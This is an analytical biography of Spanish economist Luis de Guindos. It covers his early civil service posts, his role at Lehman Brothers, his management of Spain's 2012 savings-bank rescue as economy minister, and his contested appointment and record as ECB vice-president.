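# Luis de Guindos: from Spain's economy ministry to the European Central Bank

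## Training, early government posts and Lehman Brothers, to 2011

Luis de Guindos Jurado (born in Madrid on 16 January 1960) is a Spanish economist who was Spain's economy minister from December 2011 to March 2018 and Vice-President of the European Central Bank (ECB) from 1 June 2018 to 31 May 2026. Before that he moved between private finance and government. He ran a Madrid securities firm from 1988, joined the economy ministry in 1996, and in 2006 became head of the Spanish and Portuguese business of Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank whose bankruptcy in September 2008 set off a worldwide panic. As minister he managed the rescue of Spain's failing savings banks. He reached all these offices without standing for election. In the ECB's *Interview with El País* (2026), a month before he left, he said that he belonged to no party and had never sat in parliament. He also ruled out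 returning to politics or taking a job in banking, and said he planned to teach at Comillas University and work with the business school IESE.

### The ministry, the Eurogroup and the ECB

Spain has sometimes had one ministry for the economy and the budget and sometimes two. Elena Salgado, the last Socialist minister before the change of government in 2011, ran both. Gulf News' *Lehman banker, budget expert picked to steer Spain's economy* reported that Mariano Rajoy of the conservative People's Party (PP) then divided the job between de Guindos and Cristóbal Montoro. MercoPress' *Orthodox economists will manage the Spanish economy with Rajoy* (2011) called Montoro the "treasury minister", a fair but potentially misleading translation of *Hacienda*. Montoro was responsible for taxes and public spending, while de Guindos was responsible for policy on banks and for the Treasury in the narrower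 sense, the office that sells the government's bonds.

The economy minister also represented Spain in the Eurogroup, the regular meeting of the euro countries' finance ministers. It passes no laws, but in the debt crisis its members set the terms on which a country in trouble could borrow from the others. The same ministers govern the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro countries' rescue fund, where de Guindos was Spain's governor from 2012.

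The ECB's six-member Executive Board, which includes the president and vice-president, runs the bank day to day. The Governing Council, made up of the Executive Board and the heads of the euro countries' central banks, sets interest rates. The leaders of the national governments appoint the Executive Board's members for eight years, on a recommendation from the ministers and after consulting the European Parliament and the Governing Council. Parliament can object but has no veto, as de Guindos himself said in written answers printed in its *Report on the Council recommendation for appointment of the Vice‑President* (2018). The report also contains the most exact CV he has given.

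### The state economists' corps

According to his official ECB CV, Luis de Guindos studied economics from 1977 to 1982 at CUNEF, a Madrid college with close ties to the banks, and graduated with honours. In 1984, at 24, he came first in the examination for the *Técnicos Comerciales y Economistas del Estado*, the state economists' corps.

Spain fills the senior ranks of its administration from bodies of this kind. Candidates usually study for years and take a series of written and oral exams before a panel, and those who pass hold a civil service place for life. State economists prepare forecasts, manage the public debt, staff the trade offices in Spanish embassies and represent the country at institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Most people trained to run economic policy therefore belong to one small corps, and ministers tend to appoint from it. Members can also take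 leave for a private job without giving up their place, which makes it easy to move to a bank and later return to a ministry.

In *De Guindos*, the sociologist Andrés Villena (2020) sees all this as the way a small elite keeps control of economic policy whoever wins the election. He gives good examples from the Socialist-led government of 2020. Its economy minister, Nadia Calviño, belonged to the corps, as did her chief of staff, who had earlier worked with de Guindos, and the ministry's second in command, a niece of a former governor of the Bank of Spain. Íñigo Fernández de Mesa is another example. A state economist since 1992, he worked at Lehman in 2007 and 2008 and later became secretary of state for the economy, a post de Guindos had once held (World Policy Conference, *Íñigo Fernández de Mesa*).

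Members of the corps seem clearly to help one another advance, but Villena's examples don't establish whether the country is worse governed as a result. De Guindos's first place in a competitive examination is, if anything, the clearest evidence of ability in his early record.

### Eight years under Rodrigo Rato

He did not stay long in the civil service at first. After a few years in junior posts, he left in 1988 to become chief executive of AB Asesores, a Madrid securities firm that Morgan Stanley later bought. He returned in 1996, when the PP came to power under José María Aznar and Rodrigo Rato took over the economy ministry. (Rato later headed the IMF and then Bankia, the bank at the centre of the 2012 rescue.)

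As director general for economic and competition policy (1996–2000), de Guindos ran the department that analysed the economy for the minister and investigated cartels and mergers. He was also vice-chairman of the EU's Economic Policy Committee, where national officials prepare the ministers' discussions. As secretary general (2000–2002) he covered the same field at a higher rank, and as secretary of state for economic affairs (2002–2004) he was Rato's deputy. In that last post he was secretary to the cabinet committee that reviews economic measures before the full cabinet sees them, and he sat on the EU's Economic and Financial Committee, the senior officials' counterpart to the ministers' meetings. In October 2003 he presented the government's forecast of 3% growth for 2004. Santander's *Minister of Economic Affairs, Industry and Competitiveness, Government of Spain* also lists seats on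 the boards of the state railway Renfe and the state credit institute.

In the years when Spain had to bring down its deficit and inflation to qualify for the euro, de Guindos was a director general, with a secretary of state and then Rato above him. European leaders chose the founding members in May 1998, and the currency began in January 1999, with notes and coins following in January 2002. Some short biographies credit him with overseeing Spain's entry as secretary of state, but he took up that post only after Spain had joined. He told the European Parliament that he had taken part in designing the policies that led Spain into the monetary union, and gave as examples his two later posts, both of which he took up after Spain's entry. Only his first post fits that claim, and he was then one senior official among several.

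His part in the housing boom is harder to judge, and it matters more, because the boom produced the losses he later had to deal with as minister. Critics say Rato's team let it start. *Guindos los ‘méritos’ para el BCE*, a hostile profile published in February 2018 in the real-news section of the satirical magazine Mongolia, puts the decisive moment in 2002, just as he became secretary of state. It adds that he vehemently denied there was a bubble, in office and afterwards at FAES, the PP's think tank, until the crash. Villena recalls him claiming that measures to encourage renting would remove any risk of a bubble. Villena also blames him for a decree that loosened labour law, though only the cabinet can pass one.

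A more specific charge concerns securities that savings banks later sold to the public. The two critics disagree about which instrument was involved. Villena says the government revived "participation units" in 2003, while Mongolia says preference shares became legal that year. Villena adds that the product came back from the Cayman Islands, which fits preference shares better, since Spanish banks had been issuing those through offshore subsidiaries. Either version of the charge needs a document showing what the secretary of state himself proposed, and neither critic produces one.

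As minister, de Guindos gave his own account of the boom in a prepared statement to a parliamentary inquiry, which Diario Abierto (2018) published. He dated the trouble from the end of 2003, when, he noted, Spain needed to borrow 2.8% of its GDP from abroad; by 2007 the figure was close to 9%, and in 2008 two-thirds of all investment was going into construction. That starting date suits the PP, which lost power in the spring of 2004, because it places nearly all the deterioration under its successors.

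About two-thirds of the borrowing need of 2007 built up after he had left, which supports him on timing. It is much weaker evidence about causes, because credit booms take years to grow. He seems to have known this. In his answers to the European Parliament a few weeks later, he traced the unsustainable expansions to the sharp fall in interest rates in some countries "after the launch of the euro" in 1999, when he was in the ministry. By that account, the boom was already under way under Rato, and the monetary policy set in Frankfurt was too loose for Spain. The government still had its own tools, such as taxes on housing, but de Guindos is unlikely to have pressed for their use if he did spend those years denying that there was a bubble.

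### Lehman Brothers

Sources differ on his title at Lehman. The CV he sent to Parliament lists him as "Chief Executive Officer Iberia" from April 2006 to September 2008. IESE's *Luis de Guindos* has "Executive President for Spain and Portugal". When he became minister, the Irish broadcaster RTÉ gave the title as executive chairman. All three look like translations of the Spanish title *presidente ejecutivo*.

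De Guindos is described as an adviser to Lehman because he sat on its European advisory board as well as running its business in Spain and Portugal. The Rafael del Pino Foundation's *Luis de Guindos Keynote Speech*, a notice for a lecture he gave in 2016, lists both roles, as does Santander. Descriptions of him as only an adviser leave out the larger job, while Villena overstates his role by saying he presided over Lehman in Europe.

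The difference matters because critics have drawn conclusions from the post, most crudely that de Guindos shares the blame for Lehman's collapse because he ran part of the bank. Lehman failed because of its bets on American housing, as RTÉ noted in 2011. The head of an investment bank's national office mostly brings in clients, such as companies that want to issue shares or buy a rival, while others usually decide what the bank invests in for itself. Neither Villena nor Mongolia connects the Iberian office to the American losses.

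His defenders also say that Lehman's Iberian arm was profitable when the group collapsed. The source for this claim is the magazine Mongolia, which reports it in order to attack it, objecting that the whole group had also declared enormous profits just before its fall. That is not quite right, since Lehman announced a quarterly loss of 2.8 billion dollars in June 2008, three months before the collapse. But the objection is fair in one respect, because an outsider can learn little from a regional office's profit about the quality of what it sold.

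Mongolia also accuses him of vouching publicly for Lehman's solvency until the last minute. Many others made the same mistake. IESE (2012) summarised work by its professor Pablo Fernández, who found that only one of 106 analysts' reports on Lehman between January and September 2008 advised selling the shares. The rating agency Standard & Poor's kept the bank at "A" until the day it failed. Fernández concluded that nothing had pointed to a collapse. This is a strong defence for an outside investor but a weaker one for an executive of the bank, particularly for anything he said after the June loss. Still, it is hard to infer bad faith from his assurances alone when so many others misjudged the bank.

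One Spanish transaction did link Lehman's Iberian business to losses in Spain. In 2008 the Caja de Ahorros del Mediterráneo (CAM), a large savings bank on the east coast, offered participation units to the public, and Lehman acted as a broker in the sale. Savings banks (*cajas*) were regional lenders, often run under local political influence. They had no ordinary shares to sell, which made it difficult to raise capital, so some sold participation units instead. Buyers got a claim on the savings bank's profits and bore its losses, as shareholders would, but had no vote.

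According to Villena, de Guindos addressed CAM employees and others at a private event on 24 May 2008 and encouraged them to buy. He predicted that the best business schools in the world would study the issue. Lehman was bankrupt within four months. CAM failed later, and Banco Sabadell bought it for one euro. Villena places the speech in Valencia, while Mongolia places it in Alicante. Villena also gives 50,000 as the number of securities, while Mongolia gives it as the number of ruined investors, which is likelier because 50,000 securities would have made a tiny issue. The two agree on the substance, and Mongolia refers to a video of the speech released by the Alicante edition of the newspaper *El Mundo*.

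This seems to deserve more weight than anything to do with Lehman's bankruptcy. He endorsed a risky security before an audience that included the people who would sell it, when the Spanish property market had already begun to fall and his own firm stood to earn from the sale. Villena complains that he was not penalised for it, but does not allege that he broke a rule. On this evidence, his fault was poor judgement, which was serious in a man who would later be responsible for the savings banks.

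De Guindos has mostly responded by presenting his job at Lehman as experience. He listed it among his qualifications for the ECB in 2018. Opponents of his candidacy used it against him, but none of Parliament's forty or so written questions mentioned it. Sympathetic accounts also treat it as experience. RTÉ's *Spain's De Guindos faces ECB litmus test* set his wide experience in finance against his lack of a central banking background.

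### Consultancy and company boards

When Lehman failed, the Japanese bank Nomura bought much of its European business, and de Guindos stayed on as chief executive of Nomura Securities until December 2008. He then spent a year as head of financial services at the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). From March 2010 to December 2011 he directed a research centre on the financial sector that PwC ran with IE, a Madrid business school unconnected with IESE. Iberosphere (2012) described this as a quiet life with several board seats. His CV lists seats at the electricity company Endesa and its Chilean subsidiary, the distributor Logista, and Unedisa, the publisher of *El Mundo*. According to Villena, he recommended "Austrian economics" in that newspaper in 2010 as the way out of the crisis. Economists of this school are sceptical of state intervention and cheap central bank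 credit.

The last seat on the list was at Banco Mare Nostrum (BMN), a weak group formed by the merger of several savings banks in 2010. De Guindos joined its board in 2011 and resigned that December to head the ministry responsible for repairing the sector. The seat had given him a year's inside view of a savings bank group when the sector had yet to admit most of its property losses. Years later Bankia, by then under state control, absorbed BMN. The magazine Mongolia asked whether this was a back-door rescue that suited the minister, but offered no evidence that he had intervened. It is also not obvious what he stood to gain, since he told the European Parliament in 2018 that his only financial assets were a pension plan and a holding in a mutual fund, both managed by an insurer's investment arm.

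## Economy minister during the bank rescue, 2011–2018

When de Guindos became minister in December 2011, Spanish banks still held more than €300 billion of developers' loans and repossessed property, and had admitted only part of the losses. Baudino, Herrera and Restoy (2023), in *The 2008–14 banking crisis in Spain*, calculate that lending to the real estate sector grew by 513% between 2000 and 2007, compared with 120% for all other lending. Savings banks, which had about half of the country's loans and deposits just before the crisis (Santos, 2014), expanded their real estate lending fastest.

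A bank that expects a borrower not to repay must make a provision, setting money aside to cover the loss. The provision comes out of the bank's profit or, if the profit is too small, out of its capital, the owners' money that takes losses before depositors do. A bank with little capital therefore has a motive to keep treating a bad loan as good, for instance by lending a developer the money to pay interest.

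*Reforma del sistema financiero español* (2012), the government's slides for its first reform, put banks' exposure to property developers at €323 billion in mid-2011. Banks classed €175 billion of this as problematic and had provisions for less than a third of that amount. They had no provisions for the other €148 billion, which they classed as normal. By December the total had fallen to €307 billion, but the problematic part had grown to €184 billion, according to a second set of government slides, *Reforma del Sector Financiero* (2012). The problematic share had thus risen from 54% to 60% in six months, and investors had good reason to doubt the loans that banks still classed as normal.

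### The two de Guindos decrees

De Guindos first tried to make the banks recognise their losses and pay for them. He used two royal decree-laws, which take effect as soon as the cabinet passes them and go to a parliamentary vote afterwards.

The first decree, published in the Boletín Oficial del Estado as *Real Decreto-ley 2/2012, de 3 de febrero* (2012), required banks to raise their provisions on problematic land loans to 60% of the amount outstanding and hold extra capital worth another 20%. For stalled building projects, the figures were 50% and 15%. Banks also had to set aside 7% on normal loans to developers. They had until the end of 2012 to comply, but those that merged got an extra year if the merger was large enough and they set a target for more lending to households and small firms. The government first estimated the total at about €50 billion and later at €54 billion, on top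 of some €66 billion that banks had set aside since 2008.

In *El Real Decreto-Ley 2/2012 de saneamiento del sistema financiero* (2012), Funcas, the savings banks' research foundation, called the decree an explicit recognition of a solvency problem. Analysts from the consultancy AFI, writing for Funcas, thought it a step in the right direction but doubted that banks could cope if many more normal loans went bad. They also asked whether ordinary mortgages and company loans, which the decree left alone, needed more cover against losses.

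The second decree, of 11 May, dealt with the first of these doubts. Garrigues' *Spanish Financial Sector Reform* (2012), a law firm's guide, lists the additional provisions on normal loans: 45% for land, 22% for developments in progress, 7% for finished ones and 45% for unsecured loans. Average cover on normal loans rose from 7% to 30%, at a cost of about €30 billion. Banks also had to move repossessed property into separate companies. Any bank left short of capital could apply to FROB, the state fund that put public money into failing banks, and *Real Decreto-ley 18/2012, de 11 de mayo* (2012) allowed the Bank of Spain to make such a bank apply.

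To see how the two decrees worked together, suppose a savings bank has €400 million of land loans, all secured by mortgages. Of these, €300 million are problematic and €100 million normal, which is close to the national proportion for land. The bank has already set aside provisions equal to 33% of the problematic loans, the national average.

| € million | Problematic land loans (300) | Normal land loans (100) | Total |
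|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions already made | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| New provisions, February decree | 81 | 7 | 88 |
| New provisions, May decree | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Extra capital to hold, February decree | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The bank must set aside €133 million in new provisions. If it starts with €200 million of capital and makes no profit that year, it has €67 million left. Suppose the ordinary rules require it to hold €160 million. With the extra €60 million it needs €220 million, so it is €153 million short (ignoring taxes). A commercial bank could try to raise the money by selling new shares, but a savings bank had no shares to sell, and few investors wanted its participation units.

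The plan was flawed because de Guindos could make weak banks admit their losses but had no power to make anyone cover them. In February the government had promised that the reform would not affect the public accounts, and the decree's preamble assigned the whole cost to the financial sector. But in many cases only the state could fill the capital shortfalls that the decrees exposed, and its own borrowing costs were rising.

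The provisions themselves were closer to what was needed. In its May slides, the government tested what it called an unreal scenario in which three quarters of the normal loans went bad, and found that provisions and buffers would still cover half of all problematic assets. The state later bought such assets from the rescued banks at average discounts to book value of about 46% for loans and 63% for repossessed property, and still lost money.

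### From Bankia to the European loan

Bankia was formed from seven savings banks, led by Caja Madrid, and had sold shares to the public in July 2011. Its chairman, de Guindos's former superior Rodrigo Rato, resigned on 7 May 2012, and the state took control of Bankia's parent company two days later. On 25 May the new managers restated the 2011 result from a profit of €309 million to a loss of nearly €3 billion and asked for €19 billion. The February reform had raised FROB's own funds to only €15 billion.

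Rato has since blamed de Guindos for the bank's nationalisation. The restated accounts are good evidence against that claim, but they don't show that de Guindos handled the affair well. He announced a second reform within days of Rato's departure without knowing how much Bankia would need, and investors learned the figure two weeks later. In *The real clues to the Spanish banking crisis*, the financial website The Corner calls the authorities' management of the case clumsy and criticises the Bank of Spain for skipping over it in its official history, *Report on the financial and banking crisis in Spain, 2008-2014* (2017).

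On 27 April de Guindos ruled out a bailout and said that the banks had the funding they needed. On 9 June, after a conference call with the other euro ministers, he announced that Spain would ask for up to €100 billion. He insisted that this was financial support, not a rescue. The subtitle of his memoir, *España amenazada* (2016), refers to how "we" avoided the rescue.

His distinction is partly valid. Greece, Ireland and Portugal had borrowed to finance the whole state and had accepted supervision of their budgets and much else in return. According to an AFP report carried by The Local, Spain had seemed almost certain to follow them in early 2012, but it negotiated aid for its banks alone. However, the Spanish state took out the loan and has to repay it whatever happens to the banks.

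De Guindos and Luis Linde, the new governor of the Bank of Spain, signed the memorandum with the European authorities on 23 July. The ESM's *Spain* lists three main conditions. Outside experts would examine the banks' assets and test each bank against a severe recession; banks that lacked capital would have to raise it or accept restructuring; and banks that took public money would transfer their bad property assets to a separate company. Spain also had to tighten supervision, and from January 2013 it applied a single 9% minimum for core capital, as the Bank of Spain explains in *Regulatory changes in prudential supervision*.

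The consultancy Oliver Wyman carried out the stress test on 14 banking groups with about 90% of the sector's assets. It estimated how much each bank would lose over three years if the economy shrank by 6.5% in that time, then subtracted the provisions, profits and spare capital available to absorb the losses. The estimated losses came to about €270 billion. The de Guindos decrees had demanded some €84 billion in new provisions and capital, but only for loans to developers, whereas Oliver Wyman looked at all kinds of lending. In September it put the capital shortfall at €59.3 billion, or €53.7 billion after planned mergers and tax effects. Bankia accounted for nearly €25 billion, and seven of the groups had no shortfall.

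The ESM paid out €39.47 billion in December 2012 and €1.86 billion in February 2013, €41.33 billion in all. It paid in its own notes, which FROB passed on to the banks in exchange for shares and convertible bonds. Most of the money went to Bankia, Catalunya Caixa, NCG Banco and Banco de Valencia. Four smaller groups shared the second payment, including Banco Mare Nostrum, where de Guindos had been a board member.

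The remainder, up to €2.5 billion, was for Sareb, the company that took over the rescued banks' bad property loans and buildings. Under *Real Decreto 1559/2012* (2012) it was a public limited company in which only approved financial institutions could hold shares. Private investors, mostly the healthier banks, took 55% and FROB 45%, which kept Sareb's debt out of the public accounts at first. It bought its assets for about €51 billion with state-guaranteed bonds, so taxpayers carried most of the risk from the beginning. The shareholders soon lost their money, and the European statistical office later made Spain count the debt as public.

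### The bill

The Court of Auditors put the public resources committed by the end of 2015 at €60.7 billion. The Banco de España's *Briefing note on financial assistance* (2019) gives the fullest breakdown, with figures for the end of 2018.

| Aid to the banking system, 2009–2018 | € billion |
|---|---|
| Capital from FROB | 54.4 |
| Capital from the deposit guarantee scheme | 9.7 |
| Expected cost of guarantees, mostly to buyers of failed banks | 14.4 |
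| FROB's loss on its investment in Sareb | 2.0 |
| Money already recovered | −5.2 |
| Estimated value of holdings still to be sold | −9.6 |
| **Net cost, before interest and fees** | **65.7** |

FROB bore €42.6 billion of the net cost. The deposit guarantee scheme, which the banks finance, bore the other €23.2 billion, so taxpayers did not pay for everything. About a quarter of the total came from two savings banks, Caja Castilla-La Mancha and CAM, whose rescues the authorities had settled before de Guindos took office.

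Baudino and colleagues give a later and higher estimate of around €80 billion, with the state bearing slightly less than three quarters. That would put the state's share at almost €60 billion, about €15 billion more than in the 2019 estimate, while the banks' share has hardly changed. Sareb is the most likely reason, because the earlier calculation included only FROB's loss on its stake and none of the company's guaranteed debt. The figure is not final, because the state still has shares in CaixaBank, which absorbed Bankia, and their value changes daily. De Guindos said in the ECB's *Interview with Expansión* (2026) that the government should sell the shares.

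Spain's repayments to the ESM, €29.5 billion by the fund's own count, come from the Spanish treasury, though they are sometimes mistaken for money recovered from the banks. The last instalment is due in December 2027. The banks have returned the €5.2 billion in the table, plus whatever the remaining shares sell for. The promise of February 2012 that the reform would cost the public nothing was therefore wrong by tens of billions of euros. It seems to me a more serious mistake than the denial in April, which critics quote more often.

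A finance minister can bring on a bailout by admitting that he may need one, so some denial was to be expected. But the government chose to write into a decree that the banks would pay for everything.

### Lending, growth and the small savers

Klaus Regling, the head of the ESM, called the programme "an impressive success story" when it ended. His own institution had made the loan, but the banks did stabilise and Spain needed no second programme. As his defenders point out, de Guindos also used well under half of the €100 billion credit line, though that sum included a deliberate safety margin and the outside tests never showed a need that large. Small savers also covered part of the difference between the €53.7 billion shortfall and the amount drawn.

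Many of them held preference shares, which savings banks had sold over the counter to customers who often thought they were deposits. The shares paid interest while the bank was healthy but were among the first investments to take losses. The memorandum required their holders to bear some of the cost before the state put in money. Baudino and colleagues note that most of the junior creditors who lost money this way were retail investors. At Bankia, owners of preference shares lost an average of 38% and received bank shares for the rest. Many later got their money back through arbitration or the courts by showing that the bank had misled them. The deposit guarantee scheme also spent €1.8 billion buying out small investors at two other banks.

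European state aid policy left de Guindos little room to spare these savers, and the banks had sold most of the securities before he became minister. But he signed the memorandum, and both his decrees had already allowed weak banks to postpone interest payments. He had also praised a similar product in 2008, which made him poorly suited to explain the losses.

The figures do not support the claim that the rescue restored lending. Maudos and Vives (2016) found that the stock of credit to households and firms fell by 27% between mid-2010 and the end of 2014. Some of that fall was healthy after years of growth at 16% a year, and the stock can shrink even while banks make new loans to sound firms. But both decrees gave the recovery of credit as a main purpose, and credit had not recovered a year after the programme ended.

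Growth returned in 2014 and soon passed 3% a year. In the ECB's *Interview with Financial Times* (2026), de Guindos credited the restructuring of the savings banks and the labour reform for Spain's recent good performance. In the same answer he attributed more than half of the growth to immigration, and said that productivity was still low and that the gap with Europe in GDP per head had not narrowed. Sound banks probably helped the economy to expand once demand recovered, but by his own figures the reforms explain much less of the growth than his claim suggests.

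### Whose rescue was it?

The decrees were mainly de Guindos's work. He alone proposed the first to the cabinet, and he and Montoro proposed the second jointly. The decrees gave de Guindos the power to change the coverage rates. Rajoy made the political decision to seek a loan for the banks and refuse a full bailout, while Montoro handled the tax rises and spending cuts.

The Bank of Spain had supervised the savings banks throughout the boom, and it approved each bank's plan under the decrees. In his ECB interview with *El País*, de Guindos said that Linde and his deputy, Fernando Restoy, had overseen the entire restructuring. His account gives them generous credit but also spreads the responsibility. Restoy co-wrote the 2023 study, so its favourable verdict on the programme comes partly from someone who ran it.

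Real Instituto Elcano, a Madrid think tank, concluded that decisive action came only once the European Commission, the ECB and the ESM were involved. This is a criticism of de Guindos's first six months from an institute with no obvious reason to be harsh on him, since he has sat on its board of trustees. The ECB made a larger contribution three days after Spain signed the memorandum, when its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Spain's borrowing costs then began a long fall. No Spanish minister could have achieved that alone, though the bank programme probably made it easier for Draghi to act.

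### Labour reform and missed deficit targets

The employment minister, Fátima Báñez, was formally responsible for the labour reform of February 2012. It cut compensation for unfair dismissal from 45 days' pay per year of service to 33 and let company agreements override industry-wide ones. De Guindos presented the reform abroad, and a microphone caught him telling the European commissioner Olli Rehn that it would be "extremely aggressive".

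Unemployment was about 23% when de Guindos took office, reached almost 27% in early 2013 and was below 17% when he left. Critics of the labour reform cite the rise and defenders cite the fall, but neither separates the reform's effect from those of the recession, the budget cuts and the recovery. In 2021 a Socialist-led government amended the law to give industry-wide agreements priority on pay again, but it kept the lower dismissal compensation.

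Montoro was mostly responsible for meeting budget targets, but de Guindos negotiated them in Brussels and vouched for them. In late 2015 he said that the deficit would fall below 3% of GDP in 2016, but it stayed above 4%. Spain had also missed its 2015 target of 4.2%, and the European Commission opened disciplinary proceedings. De Guindos promised that there would be no sanction, and the EU set the fine at zero. The missed targets weaken both his reputation for fiscal rigour and the accusation of relentless austerity after 2013.

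### The Eurogroup, Soria and Banco Popular

Rajoy wanted de Guindos to chair the Eurogroup as proof that Spain had recovered its standing. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, backed him in 2014. But in July 2015 the incumbent, Jeroen Dijsselbloem of the Netherlands, won ten of the 19 votes, and the ministers then made his re-election unanimous.

The Soria affair did more damage at home, and it is a strong example of the self-protecting elite Villena complained about. José Manuel Soria had resigned as industry minister in April 2016 after the Panama Papers leak linked him to offshore companies, and de Guindos took over his ministry for several months. That September the economy ministry put Soria forward for a well-paid post as an executive director of the World Bank. De Guindos defended the choice as a technical one among qualified civil servants, and Soria did belong to the state economists'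 corps, as did de Guindos. Protests came from the PP as well as the opposition, and Soria withdrew within days.

Banco Popular, a commercial bank with large property losses, failed in June 2017 when depositors withdrew their money. The ECB declared that it was failing, and the EU's bank resolution authority sold it to Santander for one euro. About 300,000 shareholders lost their entire investment, as did holders of its riskiest bonds. De Guindos had rejected a bailout, and this time no public money was used. The 2012 stress test had found Popular €3.2 billion short of capital. It avoided state aid by selling new shares, many of them to small investors, so it never had to transfer its bad property assets to Sareb and still had too many of them five years later. Popular met the legal minimum for capital when it ran out of cash, and De Guindos later defended high capital requirements at the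 ECB.

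## The disputed move to the ECB and eight years of interest-rate decisions

Spain has the fourth-largest economy in the euro area, but it had held no seat on the ECB's Executive Board since José Manuel González-Páramo's term ended in 2012, and Rajoy's government wanted one back. The vice-presidency, which Vítor Constâncio of Portugal was due to leave in May 2018, was the first of four seats to fall vacant within two years. De Guindos had been the favourite for months. Eric Maurice of EUobserver reported in *Spain's De Guindos to be ECB vice-president* that de Guindos had been looking for another senior post since losing the Eurogroup election in 2015. Coming from a centre-right government and a southern country helped him when governments shared out EU posts.

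### The contest with Philip Lane

Shortly before nominations closed on 7 February, Ireland put forward Philip Lane, governor of its central bank. Bloomberg's *Guindos's Bid for ECB Job Stirs Doubts Among Some EU Lawmakers* noted that Lane had a doctorate from Harvard and had taught at Columbia. Lane and de Guindos both appeared before the European Parliament's economic committee at an informal hearing on 15 February. According to The Local's *MEPs raise concerns over de Guindos as ECB candidate* (2018), the committee's chairman, Roberto Gualtieri, said most political groups had found Lane "more convincing".

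Ireland withdrew Lane four days later. In the Irish government's *Statement from Minister Donohoe on position of ECB Vice-President* (2018), the finance minister said that the choice should rest on consensus. A diplomat told Maurice that Ireland withdrew Lane because he had almost no support among the ministers. France officially backed de Guindos, and Germany was pushing for him. Because Lane was withdrawn, the ministers never had to choose between the two in a vote. Lane joined de Guindos on the Executive Board the following year as the ECB's chief economist.

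De Guindos still had to go through several formal steps, but only two of them had binding force.

| Date in 2018 | Body | Outcome | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | Eurogroup | Political support | None |
| 20 February | Council of the EU (finance ministers) | Recommendation | The leaders cannot appoint anyone without one |
| 7 March | ECB Governing Council | No objection | Advisory |
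| 14 March | European Parliament | 331 for, 306 against, 64 abstentions | Advisory |
| 22 March | European Council (national leaders) | Appointment for eight years | Binding |

The national leaders appointed Yves Mersch of Luxembourg in 2012 even though the European Parliament had held up his candidacy for months and then voted against him because the governments had proposed no women. De Guindos defended that decision in his written answers to Parliament, arguing that the leaders had considered its opinion and decided otherwise, rather than ignoring it.

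His public hearing on 26 February lasted an hour and a quarter. The next day the committee backed him by 27 votes to 14, with 13 abstentions. The ballot was secret, but Agence Europe's *MEPs support de Guindos' appointment to vice-president* reported that the centre-right and the liberals supported him, while the Greens and the radical left voted against.

The vote in the full Parliament was much closer. Only 47% of those taking part voted for him, but he won because abstentions do not count. In *Eurogroup refuses more democracy in appointments to the ECB executive board*, the German Green Sven Giegold (2018) argued that nobody with fewer yes votes than noes and abstentions combined should take the job. Positive Money Europe, a campaign group, attributed the result mainly to anger about the selection procedure. Members of Parliament had asked for a shortlist of three that included women,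 but the ministers proposed only de Guindos.

That explanation is probably incomplete. When Boris Vujčić, the governor of Croatia's central bank, stood for the same post in 2026, he received 460 votes (74%), with 68 against and 91 abstentions, according to Mondo Visione's *European Parliament Approves Nomination Of Boris Vujčić* (2026). The comparison is loose because a different Parliament voted, but it suggests that de Guindos's own background also lost him votes.

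### A minister at an independent central bank

MNI's *Spain's De Guindos To Get ECB VP, Some Concerns* reported that nobody had moved straight from a government to the Executive Board before. Governments borrow heavily and gain from low interest rates, while a central bank sometimes has to raise rates to control inflation. De Guindos had been responsible for selling Spain's bonds for six years. Greens/EFA's *Eurogroup is doing the ECB's credibility a disservice* (2018) added a second complaint, that the Eurogroup had a conflict of interest because it was choosing one of its own members.

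He replied that having served in a government did not make anyone less able to defend a central bank's independence. In his written answers he also said that governments had to prepare for higher interest rates and that the ECB had no duty to make their borrowing easier. Other ECB leaders had also been ministers. Constâncio had been Portugal's finance minister in 1978, and Christine Lagarde, who became the ECB's president in 2019, had been France's until 2011. But both had spent years at other institutions before joining the ECB, and de Guindos had no such gap. His assurances also did not address the complaint about the Eurogroup, which was about how the ministers had behaved.

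Part of the worry soon went away, because Spain's parliament voted Rajoy out of office on 1 June 2018, the day de Guindos started in Frankfurt. His former opponents governed Spain for his whole term, so he had no colleagues left in government to please.

The objection about experience was fair, but it had little legal weight. The treaty requires professional experience in "monetary or banking matters", and a minister who had restructured a banking system easily met the banking criterion. The ECB (2018) accordingly announced that its Governing Council had no objection. Lane was still much better qualified on monetary policy. Minutes obtained by MNI show that de Guindos said nothing about the ECB's bond purchases at the informal hearing. His later written answers were competent but stayed close to the ECB's existing position that it should keep policy loose until inflation picked up, then raise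 rates gradually and with plenty of warning. Opponents also brought up his years at Lehman, though these had little to do with his fitness to set interest rates.

Sabine Lautenschläger of Germany was then the only woman on the six-member board. De Guindos pointed out that women held six of the eight most senior posts in his ministry, and that the four board members due to leave over the next two years were all men. The complaint about the lack of women was really against the governments, and would have applied equally to Lane.

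### From negative rates to 10% inflation

The ECB does not publish how individual members vote on interest rates, so anyone judging de Guindos's independence has to rely on what he said in public and whether it seemed to serve Spain or his old party.

Observers expected de Guindos to be a hawk, though he called himself "pragmatic". An EU official told MNI that a right-wing politician would probably take a more conservative line than Constâncio, one of the board's most dovish members. RTÉ reported that de Guindos seemed likely to favour an early end to the ECB's loose policy.

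De Guindos had little chance to be a hawk at first because of the state of the economy. In September 2019, near the end of Mario Draghi's presidency, the Governing Council cut the deposit rate from −0.4% to −0.5%. This is the rate the ECB pays banks on money they leave with it overnight, so a negative rate means the banks pay the ECB. The Council also resumed buying bonds, which raises bond prices and so lowers long-term interest rates. This is useful when short-term rates cannot fall much further. Several governors publicly attacked the decision.

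In an interview with *El País*, de Guindos called this meeting the toughest institutional moment of his term, harder than any during the pandemic or the inflation that followed. He told the *Financial Times* that such a public split undermines trust in the ECB, both outside it and among its own staff. He did not tell either newspaper which side he had been on.

The ECB's pandemic purchases in 2020 came closest to testing the fears about de Guindos's independence. By his account, the ECB provided about €2 trillion to banks and bought about €2 trillion of bonds. Under its older purchase programme, it bought government bonds broadly in proportion to each country's share of the ECB's capital, which limited how far it could favour heavily indebted states. De Guindos had praised that rule in 2018. The pandemic programme allowed the ECB to depart from it temporarily, and Spain was among the countries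 that stood to gain.

He firmly defended loose monetary policy. Agence Europe's *Frankfurt Institute does not operate in an 'ivory tower'* reported that he justified the ECB's approach before the European Parliament in May 2020, two days after Germany's constitutional court criticised the bank's earlier bond purchases. Inflation across the euro area was close to zero and economies had largely shut down, so the ECB's mandate gave it good reason to act whoever was vice-president. This makes it hard to call his position partiality towards Spain.

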